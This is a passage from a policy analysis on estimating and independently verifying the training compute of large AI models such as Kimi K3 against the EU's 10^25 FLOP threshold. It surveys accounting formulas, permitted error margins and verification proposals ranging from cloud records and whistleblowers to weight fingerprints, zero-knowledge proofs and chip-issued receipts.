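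The factor of six also leaves out the comparisons between tokens. In 69 of K3's 93 layers, Moonshot replaced these with a mechanism whose compute per token does not grow with the length of the passage. In the other 24 layers, the model still compares each token with all the earlier ones. If each of K3's 96 attention heads (the units that make the comparisons) works with 128 numbers, a common width, the comparisons add about 2 per cent to the training compute per token in an 8,000-token passage. In a passage of a million tokens, the longest K3 accepts, they would take about three times as much compute as everything the formula counts. Developers usually use such long passages for only a small part of the training, but an outsider also has to ask the developer for that share.

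### The hardware-based method

The second method starts from the machines:

C = chips × running time in seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves, is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40 per cent utilisation, it sustains about 396 trillion. At that rate, ten thousand H100s perform 3.96 × 10^18 operations a second, or 3.4 × 10^23 a day, and reach 10^25 in about 29 days. They would need about 39 days at 30 per cent utilisation and 23 days at 50 per cent.

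An H100's peak speed, in operations per second, is about twice as high in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. Manufacturers sometimes advertise a figure twice as high again, which applies only when half the entries in a matrix are zero. An analyst who picks the wrong peak can be off by a factor of two or four. If the chips repeat the forward pass to save memory, a hardware count that includes the repeats comes out a third higher than a parameter-based count of the same run.

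Developers use the hardware method for planning. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. Its developers expected to have 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips for about 70 days, estimated how many operations this would allow, and designed the model to fit that total. A B200 can perform roughly 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second at peak, so at 40 per cent utilisation the chips would perform about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, enough to train the model on some 14 trillion tokens.

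Even at 100 per cent utilisation, the chips could have performed only 7 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic the maximum would be 1.4 × 10^25, but the developers would have had to sustain more than 70 per cent of the peak to reach the European threshold of 10^25, which is implausible for a run of this kind. An outsider can therefore conclude, without knowing the actual utilisation, that pre-training stayed below the threshold if the disclosed chips and dates are right. The hardware method is good at showing that a model is below the threshold when its developers had few chips.

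Much less is public about Kimi K3's hardware. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* relays a report by The Information that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including some Blackwell chips. Moonshot reportedly combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud companies because no single supplier had enough Blackwell chips. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has alleged that Moonshot also used Nvidia GB300 systems in Thailand to train its models. Estimating training compute from these accounts would require the number of chips of each type and how long each group ran.

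### Comparing the two results

The two methods use different inputs, so a large mistake in one will usually make their results disagree. A regulator can check for this by dividing the parameter-based figure by the number of operations the chips could have performed at peak speed. The result is the utilisation the run must have achieved if both sets of records are correct.

Large training runs typically achieve about 30 to 50 per cent of the chips' peak throughput in 16-bit arithmetic. If the calculated figure is above 100 per cent, at least one of the records must be wrong. If it is 10 per cent, the chips probably spent much of their time on work that the provider did not include in its token count.

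This check is too coarse near a threshold, though. Suppose a provider declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP and its logs show 10,000 H100s running for 29 days. At peak speed the chips would have performed 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so the declared figure implies 32 per cent utilisation. At a little over 40 per cent, the same run would have passed 10^25 FLOP. Both rates are ordinary, so to tell the two cases apart the regulator needs the measured utilisation, which the provider measures itself.

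Some disagreements also have innocent explanations, because developers run tests, restart after faults and abandon experiments. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, with specific exclusions. An abandoned experiment does not count under that rule, although its chip-hours may appear in the same logs as those of the successful run. A provider could therefore hide a stage of training by attributing its chip-hours to failed experiments. Signed records from the hardware would make the chip-hours harder to falsify, but the regulator would still have to find out what the chips were used for.

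The comparison will therefore probably catch a provider that leaves out half its training compute, but probably not one that leaves out a fifth.

### Kimi K3 and comparable models

With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 takes 6 × 104 billion = 6.24 × 10^11 FLOP to train on each token. Pre-training alone would cross the European threshold at about 16 trillion tokens and the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP at about 160 trillion.

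Moonshot's launch post (2026), the model card, and the abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), all give K3's size but not the number of tokens it was trained on. The token count cannot be calculated from the weights either. If Moonshot had trained one copy of K3 on 15 trillion tokens and another on 30 trillion, the two sets of files would have the same size and layout and would differ only in their values. The published weights are therefore not enough to determine whether K3's training compute is above 10^25 FLOP.

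The training compute of K3's predecessor is easier to estimate. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the European threshold. If Moonshot had trained K3 on the same number of tokens, pre-training would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3 per cent less than the threshold. Generating about 400 billion tokens for reinforcement learning and training on them would then have been enough to cross it.

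Moonshot probably used more tokens than that. In January 2026 it released Kimi K2.5, made by training K2's base model on a further 15 trillion tokens of text and other material such as images (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The additional training took about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and brought the total to 5.9 × 10^24. The formula also covers image tokens because they pass through the same parameters as text tokens. The separate component that turns images into tokens adds little compute (in K3 it has only 401 million parameters).

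If K3 received as many tokens as K2 and K2.5 together, its pre-training took about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. K3 is probably above the European threshold, since a developer would not normally use only half as much data for a model with three times as many active parameters. But this is inferred from Moonshot's habits, and a provider could dispute it simply by stating a lower number.

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, reportedly has 49 billion active parameters. If so, it would reach 10^25 FLOP after training on about 34 trillion tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the same number of active parameters, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on Moonshot's report. Pre-training on 20 trillion tokens would take 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model of this size and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for K3.

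| Model | Active parameters | FLOP per token | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 | Pre-training compute from stated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 1.92 × 10^11 | 52 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 1.92 × 10^11 | 52 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24, including K2 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion (reported) | 2.94 × 10^11 | 34 trillion | no token count to use |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 6.24 × 10^11 | 16 trillion | no token count to use |

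### What the weights reveal about training

Besides the number of parameters, a release normally includes a configuration file that describes the model's architecture. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) used K3's file to work out which layers use which kind of attention. It found full attention in every fourth layer and in the last one, the same pattern as in Kimi-Linear-48B, a much smaller model from the same company. A regulator can use such a file to check the parameter counts a provider declares. The provider cannot easily falsify the file, because the model will not run properly if the description is wrong.

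The weights can also show whether a developer built one model from another, which matters because the European threshold applies to cumulative compute. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so the matrices of two unrelated models do not match entry by entry. A close match is strong evidence that one model came from the other. Kimi K2.5 is a simple case because it continues K2's training on the same architecture. An outsider who missed the connection would count 15 trillion tokens instead of 30.5 trillion and underestimate the training compute by about half.

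Ancestry can be harder to trace when a developer changes the architecture. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 250 billion parameters that began with weights selectively transferred from Solar Open 1. The developers kept the tokenizer and the number and width of layers but increased the number of experts from 128 to 320. The shared tokenizer and dimensions would suggest that the models are related but would not prove that weights were reused, since a company can also reuse a design and train it from scratch. Comparing the weight matrices might settle whether they were reused, though the match fades as the developer trains the new model further. The comparison would not show how much compute went into the transferred weights.

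Even less can be determined about the training data. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that Moonshot published K3's weights, code and data collection method, but not its training datasets. The number of training tokens is hard to infer from the model's performance, which generally improves with more training but also with better data and architectures. Moonshot claims to have made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, and an estimate that ignored a gain of that size would be far too high.

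The compute used in later training stages is the biggest unknown for a near-threshold model. According to the commentary on Moonshot's report, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes (temporary, isolated computers in which the model attempts tasks) for K3's reinforcement learning and evaluation. Suppose each sandbox held one attempt and Moonshot trained the model on all of them. If the attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, this stage would have taken about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4 per cent of the European threshold. At 100,000 tokens, it would have taken 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 43 per cent. Both lengths are plausible for long software tasks, and some sandboxes served only for evaluation, so compute cannot be estimated reliably from the number of sandboxes.

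Moonshot also trained nine intermediate "teacher" models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into the single model it published, K3. The K3 download doesn't include the teachers or their training logs. How much of the teachers' compute counts toward K3's total depends partly on definitions, and Erben and colleagues offer separate guidance for distillation.

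Synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, creates a similar problem. Producing it takes compute, and it may come from another company's model. Kratsios alleges that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models on a large scale to develop K3. If that is true, some of the computation behind K3's training data ran on machines serving Anthropic's models and would not appear in Moonshot's chip records. Nobody could measure that computation from K3's weights, though K3's writing style might hint at the data's source.

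### The permitted margin of error

The Commission's guidelines let providers estimate their training compute. The margin of error usually attributed to the annex is 30 per cent of the reported figure. With that margin, the actual compute behind a declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, so a provider could stay within the permitted error while its model was above the threshold. For this declared figure, the same is true of any margin wider than 25 per cent.

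With a 30 per cent margin of error, any declaration between about 7.7 × 10^24 and the threshold of 10^25 could come from a model that is actually above the threshold. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. A provider that honestly arrived at 8 × 10^24 would therefore have a good argument for not notifying, even if a better calculation later put the model above the threshold. A provider that knew the true figure was 10.4 × 10^24 could also declare 8 × 10^24, and nobody could tell from the number alone that it had lied.

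A margin of 30 per cent is reasonable for an estimate based on hardware, because assuming 40 per cent utilisation instead of 32 raises the result by a quarter. The margin is wider than necessary for pre-training, because the provider knows the number of steps, the batch size and the active parameters and can calculate the compute closely from them. Most of the provider's uncertainty is about the later stages of training.

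The Commission could narrow the range by asking the provider to report the compute for each stage separately. Suppose the provider breaks down its total of 8 × 10^24 into 7.4 × 10^24 for pre-training, calculated from exact counts, and 0.6 × 10^24 for all later stages, where the estimate could be off by 30 per cent. The total then lies between about 7.8 × 10^24 and 8.2 × 10^24. The model would exceed the threshold only if the later stages had used more than four times the declared amount, or if the provider had misstated its training records.

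## Whether a developer's compute figures can be independently verified

A breakdown by stage narrows the range of honest error, but every number in it still comes from the provider. Compute verification means checking those numbers against evidence that the provider does not wholly control. It requires confirming the declared figures, such as 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, and showing that no relevant training went undeclared. A regulator that confirms every declared figure could still put a model on the wrong side of the threshold if the declaration omits a later training stage.

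Much of the research on verification concerns treaties between states, under which inspectors would have to rule out secret models. An open-weight model near a legal threshold is an easier case because the regulator already knows it exists and only has to establish whether the developer's list of training stages is complete. However, several of the available methods can't detect concealed training.

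### Logs, invoices and inspections

The regulator can start with existing records. The provider's logs record which chips ran, for how long and on which job, and its suppliers have invoices for rented chips and electricity. The suppliers' copies are better evidence, because a power company has no stake in the model's legal tier. Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator also make its own estimate from energy consumption and compare it with the two they want from the provider.

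Ten thousand H100s, with their cooling and other equipment, draw about 10 megawatts. Over the 29 days they need to perform 10^25 FLOP, they use about 7 million kilowatt-hours. If the provider says that training took 20 days, but the bills show 7 million kilowatt-hours for a building that did nothing else, nine days of electricity are unaccounted for. Most data centres do a lot of other work, though. Ansari points out that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives a rate of false alarms.

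Comparing documents takes little beyond staff time, but it is imprecise. Erben and colleagues would treat two estimates as implausibly far apart if they differed by more than a factor of ten, and they note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. For a model near the threshold, the difference that matters is usually 10 to 30 per cent. Erben and colleagues also concede that comparing a provider's disclosures with one another does not let a regulator detect fraud.

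They nevertheless rate the method as highly feasible because Article 53 of the EU AI Act already requires providers to document their compute and energy use. That is less true for open-weight models below the threshold because of the open-source exemption. The Commission would have to ask an exempt provider for the underlying records, and the provider may not have kept them.

Inspectors can also visit the data centre, count the chips, read the power meters and compare the logs on the machines with the copies they received. Ansari rates inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues, whose work Ansari summarises, describe four levels of assurance for AI audits. The highest involves short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for active deception, and they say it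 is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

### Records from cloud providers

If a developer rents its chips, Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator use the cloud company's records. The regulator would first identify the type of work. A customer who rented tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks was probably training a large model. The regulator would then calculate how much computation the customer could have performed, using the hardware-based method with an assumed utilisation.

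The result is an upper limit on the size of the training run, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work. For a small customer, this limit can be enough to show that a model is below the European threshold. Two thousand H100s rented for 60 days could perform about 1.03 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic if they never paused, and about 5.1 × 10^24 at 50 per cent utilisation, which is at the high end of normal. If the customer had no other chips, the rental record would be sufficient without any evidence from the model's provider. A customer with ten thousand chips for the same period could have reached twice the threshold, so the cloud company would have to give more detail about how the chips were used.

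Software can help verify a developer's compute figures. Ansari describes classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. They used signals such as power draw, network traffic and memory traffic, so the cloud company did not have to read the customer's code. But researchers tested them on customers who were not trying to mislead anyone. A classifier also shows only that training is taking place, and a regulator would need to know which model was being trained.

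This method requires the regulator to trust the cloud company instead of the provider. That helps little if the two belong to the same group, as they do at several large technology companies. Jurisdiction is another problem, since Erben and colleagues report that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary version, in which a provider asks its cloud company for the data and submits it as proof of compliance. This seems well suited to near-threshold models, because a provider below the threshold has a reason to ask, and any provider that declined would invite further questions.

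Regulators could also require cloud companies to identify their large customers, as banks must. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, as summarised by Ansari, each company would add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at data or code. Ansari rates such schemes as near-term because the companies would still have to coordinate with one another. Kimi K3 would have required this coordination, because Moonshot reportedly used at least two cloud companies and no single company would have had the whole total.

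### Monitoring large clusters and protecting whistleblowers

With a map of large computing clusters, a regulator would know who is able to train a model above the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose to build one from company announcements, mandatory reports and sales records from chip vendors, with satellite images and energy data as a last resort. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s.

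The cluster size at which reporting begins would need some thought. The 2023 US executive order set it at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster that size performs 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, in about three days. A cluster a tenth as large would not have had to be reported, yet it could train a model past that threshold in a month.

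*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) assesses how well proposed treaty measures would work as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. It finds that satellite surveillance is reliable for facilities above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might fail below that. It also reports that the research institute Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities Epoch AI identified hold only 15 per cent of the chips. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would find more.

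For an open-weight model, the map is mainly useful for choosing where to investigate. It can show that a provider has access to more chips than it disclosed, but not what those chips were used for.

Whistleblowing is one of the few methods that serve both tasks equally well, because an engineer who worked on the model might know that a declared figure is wrong or that a whole stage is missing. Article 87 of the EU AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU law. Erben and colleagues would add secure anonymous channels for employees of both AI developers and cloud companies, and let the enforcement authority decide whether the directive is enough.

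Such a channel costs very little and could open immediately, but it works only if somebody who knows the total realises that it matters legally and is willing to take the risk of reporting it. European protection is also likely to mean less to an engineer who lives and works outside the Union, as the employees of many open-weight developers do. The channel can expose a false figure, but a lack of reports is only weak evidence that a figure is accurate.

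### Weight fingerprints and training transcripts

The remaining methods produce evidence during training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the best-known design, which relies on a record of the model's weights at intermediate points in training, because such a record is hard to fake.

Each chip in a training run holds part of the model's weights in its memory. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) occasionally copies that part and stores a fingerprint of it, a short code calculated from the weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint, but if someone later presents different weights, the fingerprints will not match.

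The developer keeps a training transcript for each model, containing the training data, the settings and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. Inspectors later take a random sample of the developer's chips and read the stored fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the developer has to supply the transcript of the run that produced it. The two sides then repeat parts of the training to check that the transcript leads to the fingerprinted weights. They could do this on a neutral cluster that both trust, so that the inspectors never take the model or data away.

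Training adjusts a model in many small steps, each starting from the result of the previous one. If a transcript omits some of the training, the declared data and settings will at some point fail to lead from one checkpoint to the next. Once inspectors accept a transcript, they can count its steps and tokens and calculate the compute with the usual formula.

The inspectors can repeat a random sample of the training intervals between checkpoints instead of the whole run. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP and has 3,000 checkpoints. Repeating 30 intervals takes 1 per cent of the original compute, or between two and three days on a thousand H100s. If a tenth of the intervals did not match, 30 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. Storage is a larger burden. A checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 3,000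 of them fill 420 terabytes. To resume training exactly, the developer also has to save the training algorithm's running values (the optimizer state), which are usually several times as large.

Checking the logs of a random sample of chips can reveal training that a developer did not declare. If 2 per cent of the developer's chips took part in an undeclared run, and their logs cover that run, a random sample of 150 chips has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The sample size hardly depends on how many chips the developer owns, so the method is practical even for very large data centres. It requires a complete list of the developer's chips, so Shavit proposes that governments track chips from the factory onwards.

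Shavit presents this as a high-level design with open problems. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and it may be impossible to add them. The scheme also requires trusting the chipmaker's firmware and whoever tracks the supply chain. Ansari, writing three years later, still lists it among the mechanisms that need research and development.

One open problem is that repeated training never gives exactly the same result. Computers round off fractions, and different chips add numbers in different orders, so tiny differences appear and grow. An inspector then has to decide whether a mismatch comes from rounding or from a false transcript. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way to control for these differences, but the trainer has to store extra data at each training step. The extra data came to 1.2 megabytes a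 step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards.

### Proof of the training data

The figure outsiders most often lack is the number of training tokens. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose methods for checking it. They define a proof-of-training-data as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. Such a procedure could also verify the amount of data and compute used.

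In one of their methods, the developer commits in advance to a seed, the number from which a program generates the random starting weights and, usually, the random order of the training data. The verifier can check this commitment, so the developer can't choose the random numbers afterwards to fit a story about how training went.

Another method uses the fact that a model temporarily overfits to data it has just trained on, so it predicts those passages unusually well. The verifier measures how well a checkpoint predicts the passages that the developer says it has just trained on. If it does no better on them than on comparable text, the developer probably did not use them at that point. This takes much less compute than repeating the training, because the verifier only has to run the model forwards.

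In experiments by Choi and colleagues, these procedures caught many kinds of attempted deception, including all known attacks on proof-of-learning, an earlier method. But the overfitting test can only examine passages that someone names. To rule out additional training, the verifier would still have to rerun some of the training intervals and check whether the named data were enough to produce the next checkpoint. The developer must also give the verifier access to checkpoints and data, which many developers would consider their most valuable secrets.

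### Zero-knowledge proofs

In principle, cryptography could let a regulator check a developer's compute figures without access to the model's weights or training data. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a particular set of weights resulted from a stated number of training steps on a particular data set, while keeping the weights and data secret. The regulator would have to trust very little besides the mathematics.

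The difficulty is the amount of computation required, since the developer has to turn every multiplication in training into a mathematical statement and prove it. Kaizen, a system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, is one of the most advanced attempts. Separate proofs for every training step would add up to an enormous file, so Kaizen chains them together. Each proof covers the current step and confirms that the previous step had a valid proof. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), a survey of the field, Kaizen is 43 times as fast as other chained schemes and uses 224 times less memory.

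Kaizen is still far too slow for language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a simplified, 10-million-parameter version of VGG-11. The smaller LLM-jp-4 model took 3 million steps in its first training phase. At 15 minutes each, proving them would take 86 years, and the model has more than 800 times as many parameters as the network on which Abbaszadeh and colleagues measured Kaizen.

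Other systems are faster on simpler networks. *zkDL* (2023) reports proving each training step in less than a second for an eight-layer network, also with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving 3 million steps of the smaller LLM-jp-4 model would take about 80 years, before allowing for its larger batches. Developers could divide the work among many machines, but the proof would need far more computation than the training.

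*Optimistic Verifiable Training* estimates that its approach, in which an auditor repeats the training, is about 220 times as efficient as Kaizen on the same kind of network. However, the auditor has to see the data and the model.

Liang and colleagues prove a model's test result, having given up on proving the training itself. The developer makes a cryptographic commitment to the finished weights, a fingerprint that prevents it from swapping them later. The auditor chooses the test material, and the developer proves what score the committed weights achieved on it. For passages of 512 tokens, the main calculations in this proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. This could be useful for capability audits, but the proof doesn't show how much compute went into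 the model.

### Chips that issue signed receipts

Several researchers suggest having the hardware count operations as it performs them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, simpler processor that observes everything entering and leaving the chip. This "guarantee processor" can issue attestations, or signed statements about what the chip did. If someone opens the enclosure, the processor erases its secret signing key.

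A training run involves thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so adding up their work correctly takes some care. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends it back. If each message carries a single running total, B returns a total of 3,000 and A adds that to its own 2,000, making 5,000. The true figure is 3,000. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, avoid this double counting by keeping a separate entry for every chip:

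1. The operator turns each chip off and on again to clear its memory. The guarantee processor gives the chip a new identity and sets its count to zero.
2. While the chip works, the processor adds the chip's operations to its entry.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches its whole list of chips and counts.
4. The receiving processor merges the list with its own and keeps the higher count for each chip.
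5. When the finished weights leave the cluster, the processor signs a certificate containing the list. The sum of the entries is the training total.

The list takes up about 30 megabytes for a cluster of a million chips, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips exchange anyway. The processors also have to record the quantity and a fingerprint of any data that enters from outside, because another model may have produced it. An auditor who has inspected the data can later use these records to confirm where it came from.

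This method measures all the compute that could have influenced the final weights. Moonshot's nine teacher models for Kimi K3 would count automatically if they had trained on such chips, and most abandoned experiments would not count, because their results never reached the published model. That is close to what the EU's threshold is meant to capture, although the law and the hardware could still treat synthetic data differently. The certificate could confirm that training took less than 10^25 FLOP without revealing the exact total, because the regulator needs no more than that for a model near the threshold.

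Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside team could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. As a rough guide, they think the hardware should add no more than 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of a data centre, or 5 per cent if regulation requires it. Time is the greater obstacle. If a manufacturer built the processor into its chips, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace the old ones in leading AI development. Replacing the network card on existing chips could be quicker, and they think a tamper-evident enclosure would be possible within one to three years.

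They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. That now looks unrealistic, as Ansari's April 2026 assessment found no functional prototype of on-chip metering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, and lists open problems including physical tampering, leaks of trade secrets, cost and the variety of chips and networks in use. Regulators would also have to trust the companies that make the processor and its enclosure. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that anyone can inspect it.

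### Balancing a data centre's books

A certificate covers the training that led to one set of weights. A regulator could look for missing training through compute accounting, which checks whether the declared workloads of a whole data centre add up to its capacity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes attaching a number of chip-hours to each workload certificate. If the verifier already knows how many chips there are and that they ran almost continuously, the developer can account for all their time only by handing over every certificate.

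Suppose a developer has a data centre with 10,000 H100s and declares that it trained an open-weight model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The data centre has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days, which the developer accounts for as follows.

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Pre-training of the open-weight model | 5.6 million |
| Later training of the same model | 0.7 million |
| Answering customers' requests | 9.5 million |
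| Research experiments | 3.0 million |
| Repairs and idle time | 1.3 million |
| Unexplained | 1.5 million |
| Capacity | 21.6 million |

At 40 per cent utilisation, the two training entries correspond to 8 × 10^24 and 1 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the declaration. The unexplained 1.5 million chip-hours are only 7 per cent of capacity, but they could have supplied another 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If all of that went into the model, its total would be 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. To rule this out, the developer has to reduce the unexplained time to less than about 0.7 million chip-hours, or 3 per cent of capacity. In a data centre ten times as large, the unexplained time would have to be less than 0.3 per cent of capacity.

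The other entries in the developer's compute accounts need evidence too. If nobody checks that 9.5 million chip-hours went to customers, the totals can add up even if the training figure is false. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that verifiers repeat a sample of the declared work and classify the rest by its technical signals. It estimates that compute accounting could be ready in less than a year, much sooner than new chips.

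It also warns that calculations repeated to save memory can make a developer's compute figures appear not to add up. In its example, a developer declares 10^25 FLOP for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, so a verifier who subtracted one figure from the other would wrongly conclude that 5 × 10^24 FLOP was unaccounted for. Counting in chip-hours avoids this, but the verifier then needs a reliable figure for utilisation to convert the hours into FLOP.

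### What is ready now

In a taxonomy of 20 hardware mechanisms, Ansari rates each on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative and concludes that those most needed for verifying treaties, such as proof of training and on-chip metering, are the least mature. Secure environments that could attest to a whole training run also need more research, because current ones on AI chips cover one chip at a time and a large run uses thousands.

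Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight proposals for international agreements, think governments could control the chips they know about, if necessary by shutting a facility down, and could track new chips because so few factories make them. They see the weakness in finding existing chips whose locations are unknown. This is the first task to become impossible as the relevant amount of compute falls, and it gets less attention in most proposals.

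Their finding is less worrying here than it sounds, because most providers of near-threshold models are companies with known data centres or cloud contracts, and the main question is what their chips were used for. Ansari's finding matters more, because the mechanisms needed to establish that are the immature ones.

Some working software exists on a small scale. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a training platform that acts as a neutral observer. A developer submits a model, a data set and settings through a restricted interface. The platform carries out the training itself, records the inputs, the number of passes through the data, the batch size and the computing resources used, and then signs the record. In tests, it reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files and added negligible overhead.

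The platform's record can be trusted because developers can't run their own code on it, but no leading developer would accept that restriction. The platform handles only classification and regression tasks, which are far simpler than training a language model, and Vandendriessche and colleagues say it is not for production use. They suggest a government consumer protection agency could back a larger version. AICert, an older tool they describe, uses security hardware to link a model's training settings and data to its final weights, but it supports only fine-tuning in one predefined software environment. Even that could be useful for a model near a threshold, because later training may determine whether the model crosses it.

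### Models that are already trained

Most near-threshold models were trained on chips that didn't keep fingerprints or issue receipts. Nobody can create those records afterwards, so a regulator has fewer methods for examining such a model.

| Method | Whom the regulator has to trust | Readiness | Use after training has finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and invoices | the provider and its suppliers | now | yes, if they kept them |
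| Cloud records | the cloud company | now | yes, if it kept them |
| Whistleblowers | the employee | now | yes |
| Repeating parts of the training | whoever runs the neutral cluster | small-scale research | only with saved data and checkpoints |
| Weight fingerprints on chips | the chipmaker and supply-chain monitors | needs research | no |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | almost nobody | networks of about 10 million parameters | possible in principle, but far too expensive |
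| Signed receipts from chips | makers of the processor and enclosure | needs research | no |
| Compute accounting | whoever confirms capacity and workloads | under a year, on one estimate | only as far as the records go back |

Repeating parts of the training looks like the most promising of these methods for checking a disputed figure, and it works better for open-weight models than for closed ones. Its usual weakness is the difficulty of confirming that the transcript belongs to the model in question. When the weights are public, anyone can check this by comparing the last checkpoint with the published file. If the checkpoints lead back in an unbroken chain to random starting weights, the verifier has strong evidence that the list of training steps is complete. The chain doesn't cover compute used elsewhere for synthetic data or teacher models, so the regulator would need separate records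 for that.

The provider must have kept the checkpoints, however, and no existing threshold law requires providers below the threshold to do so. A regulator could ask them to keep checkpoints long before any new chips arrive. For a model of 70 billion parameters, the checkpoints would take up some hundreds of terabytes, and storing them would cost little compared with the training.

### A test of the competing claims

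Erben and colleagues disagree with Ansari about how far to trust existing records. An experiment could settle much of this disagreement, and most of the experiment would be cheap.

One team would train 20 small language models, each with close to 10^22 FLOP, and treat that figure as the legal threshold. A thousand H100s can train one of these models in about seven hours. The team would declare a figure below the threshold for every model. For half of the models, chosen at random, the declaration would leave out a training stage, and the true total would be above the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, which implies about $140,000 for all 20 runs.

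A second team, acting as the regulator, would judge which models were really above the threshold. It would receive the evidence in three stages: the provider's two calculations, then the invoices and cloud records, then the checkpoints and data, with permission to repeat parts of the training. After each stage it would commit to an answer and record how long the work took. If it classified all 20 models correctly at any stage, its true error rate with that evidence would probably be below 14 per cent.

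If the second team succeeded using only invoices and cloud records, regulators would have little reason to wait for new hardware. If it also needed the checkpoints, it would make sense to require providers to keep them. If it failed even with the checkpoints, Ansari's case for metering compute on the chips would be much stronger, and declared compute would be a poor basis for deciding which near-threshold models to leave alone.

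Small runs can't reproduce every problem of a cluster with thousands of chips, such as frequent hardware failures and logs that include hundreds of other jobs, so the researchers would need at least one full-scale trial with a commercial provider. A company that has kept the checkpoints of a near-threshold open-weight model could volunteer. Because its weights are already public, it would have less to lose from the inspection than the developer of a closed model.

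## When checks should happen and how often

A verified compute figure covers only the compute used up to the day of the check. The total keeps rising as the provider generates synthetic data, fine-tunes the model and trains it with reinforcement learning, and other companies can add to it once the weights are public. A regulator that finds a model below the threshold at the end of pre-training still has to ask how much more training will follow.

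Until recently, developers usually used very little compute for post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B, a Meta model from 2024, took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training it. DeepSeek then used about 20 per cent of the compute budget for its R1 model on post-training, which Erben and colleagues say they would probably not have predicted a year earlier. If post-training takes a fifth of the total, any model that finishes pre-training with more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP will end up above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

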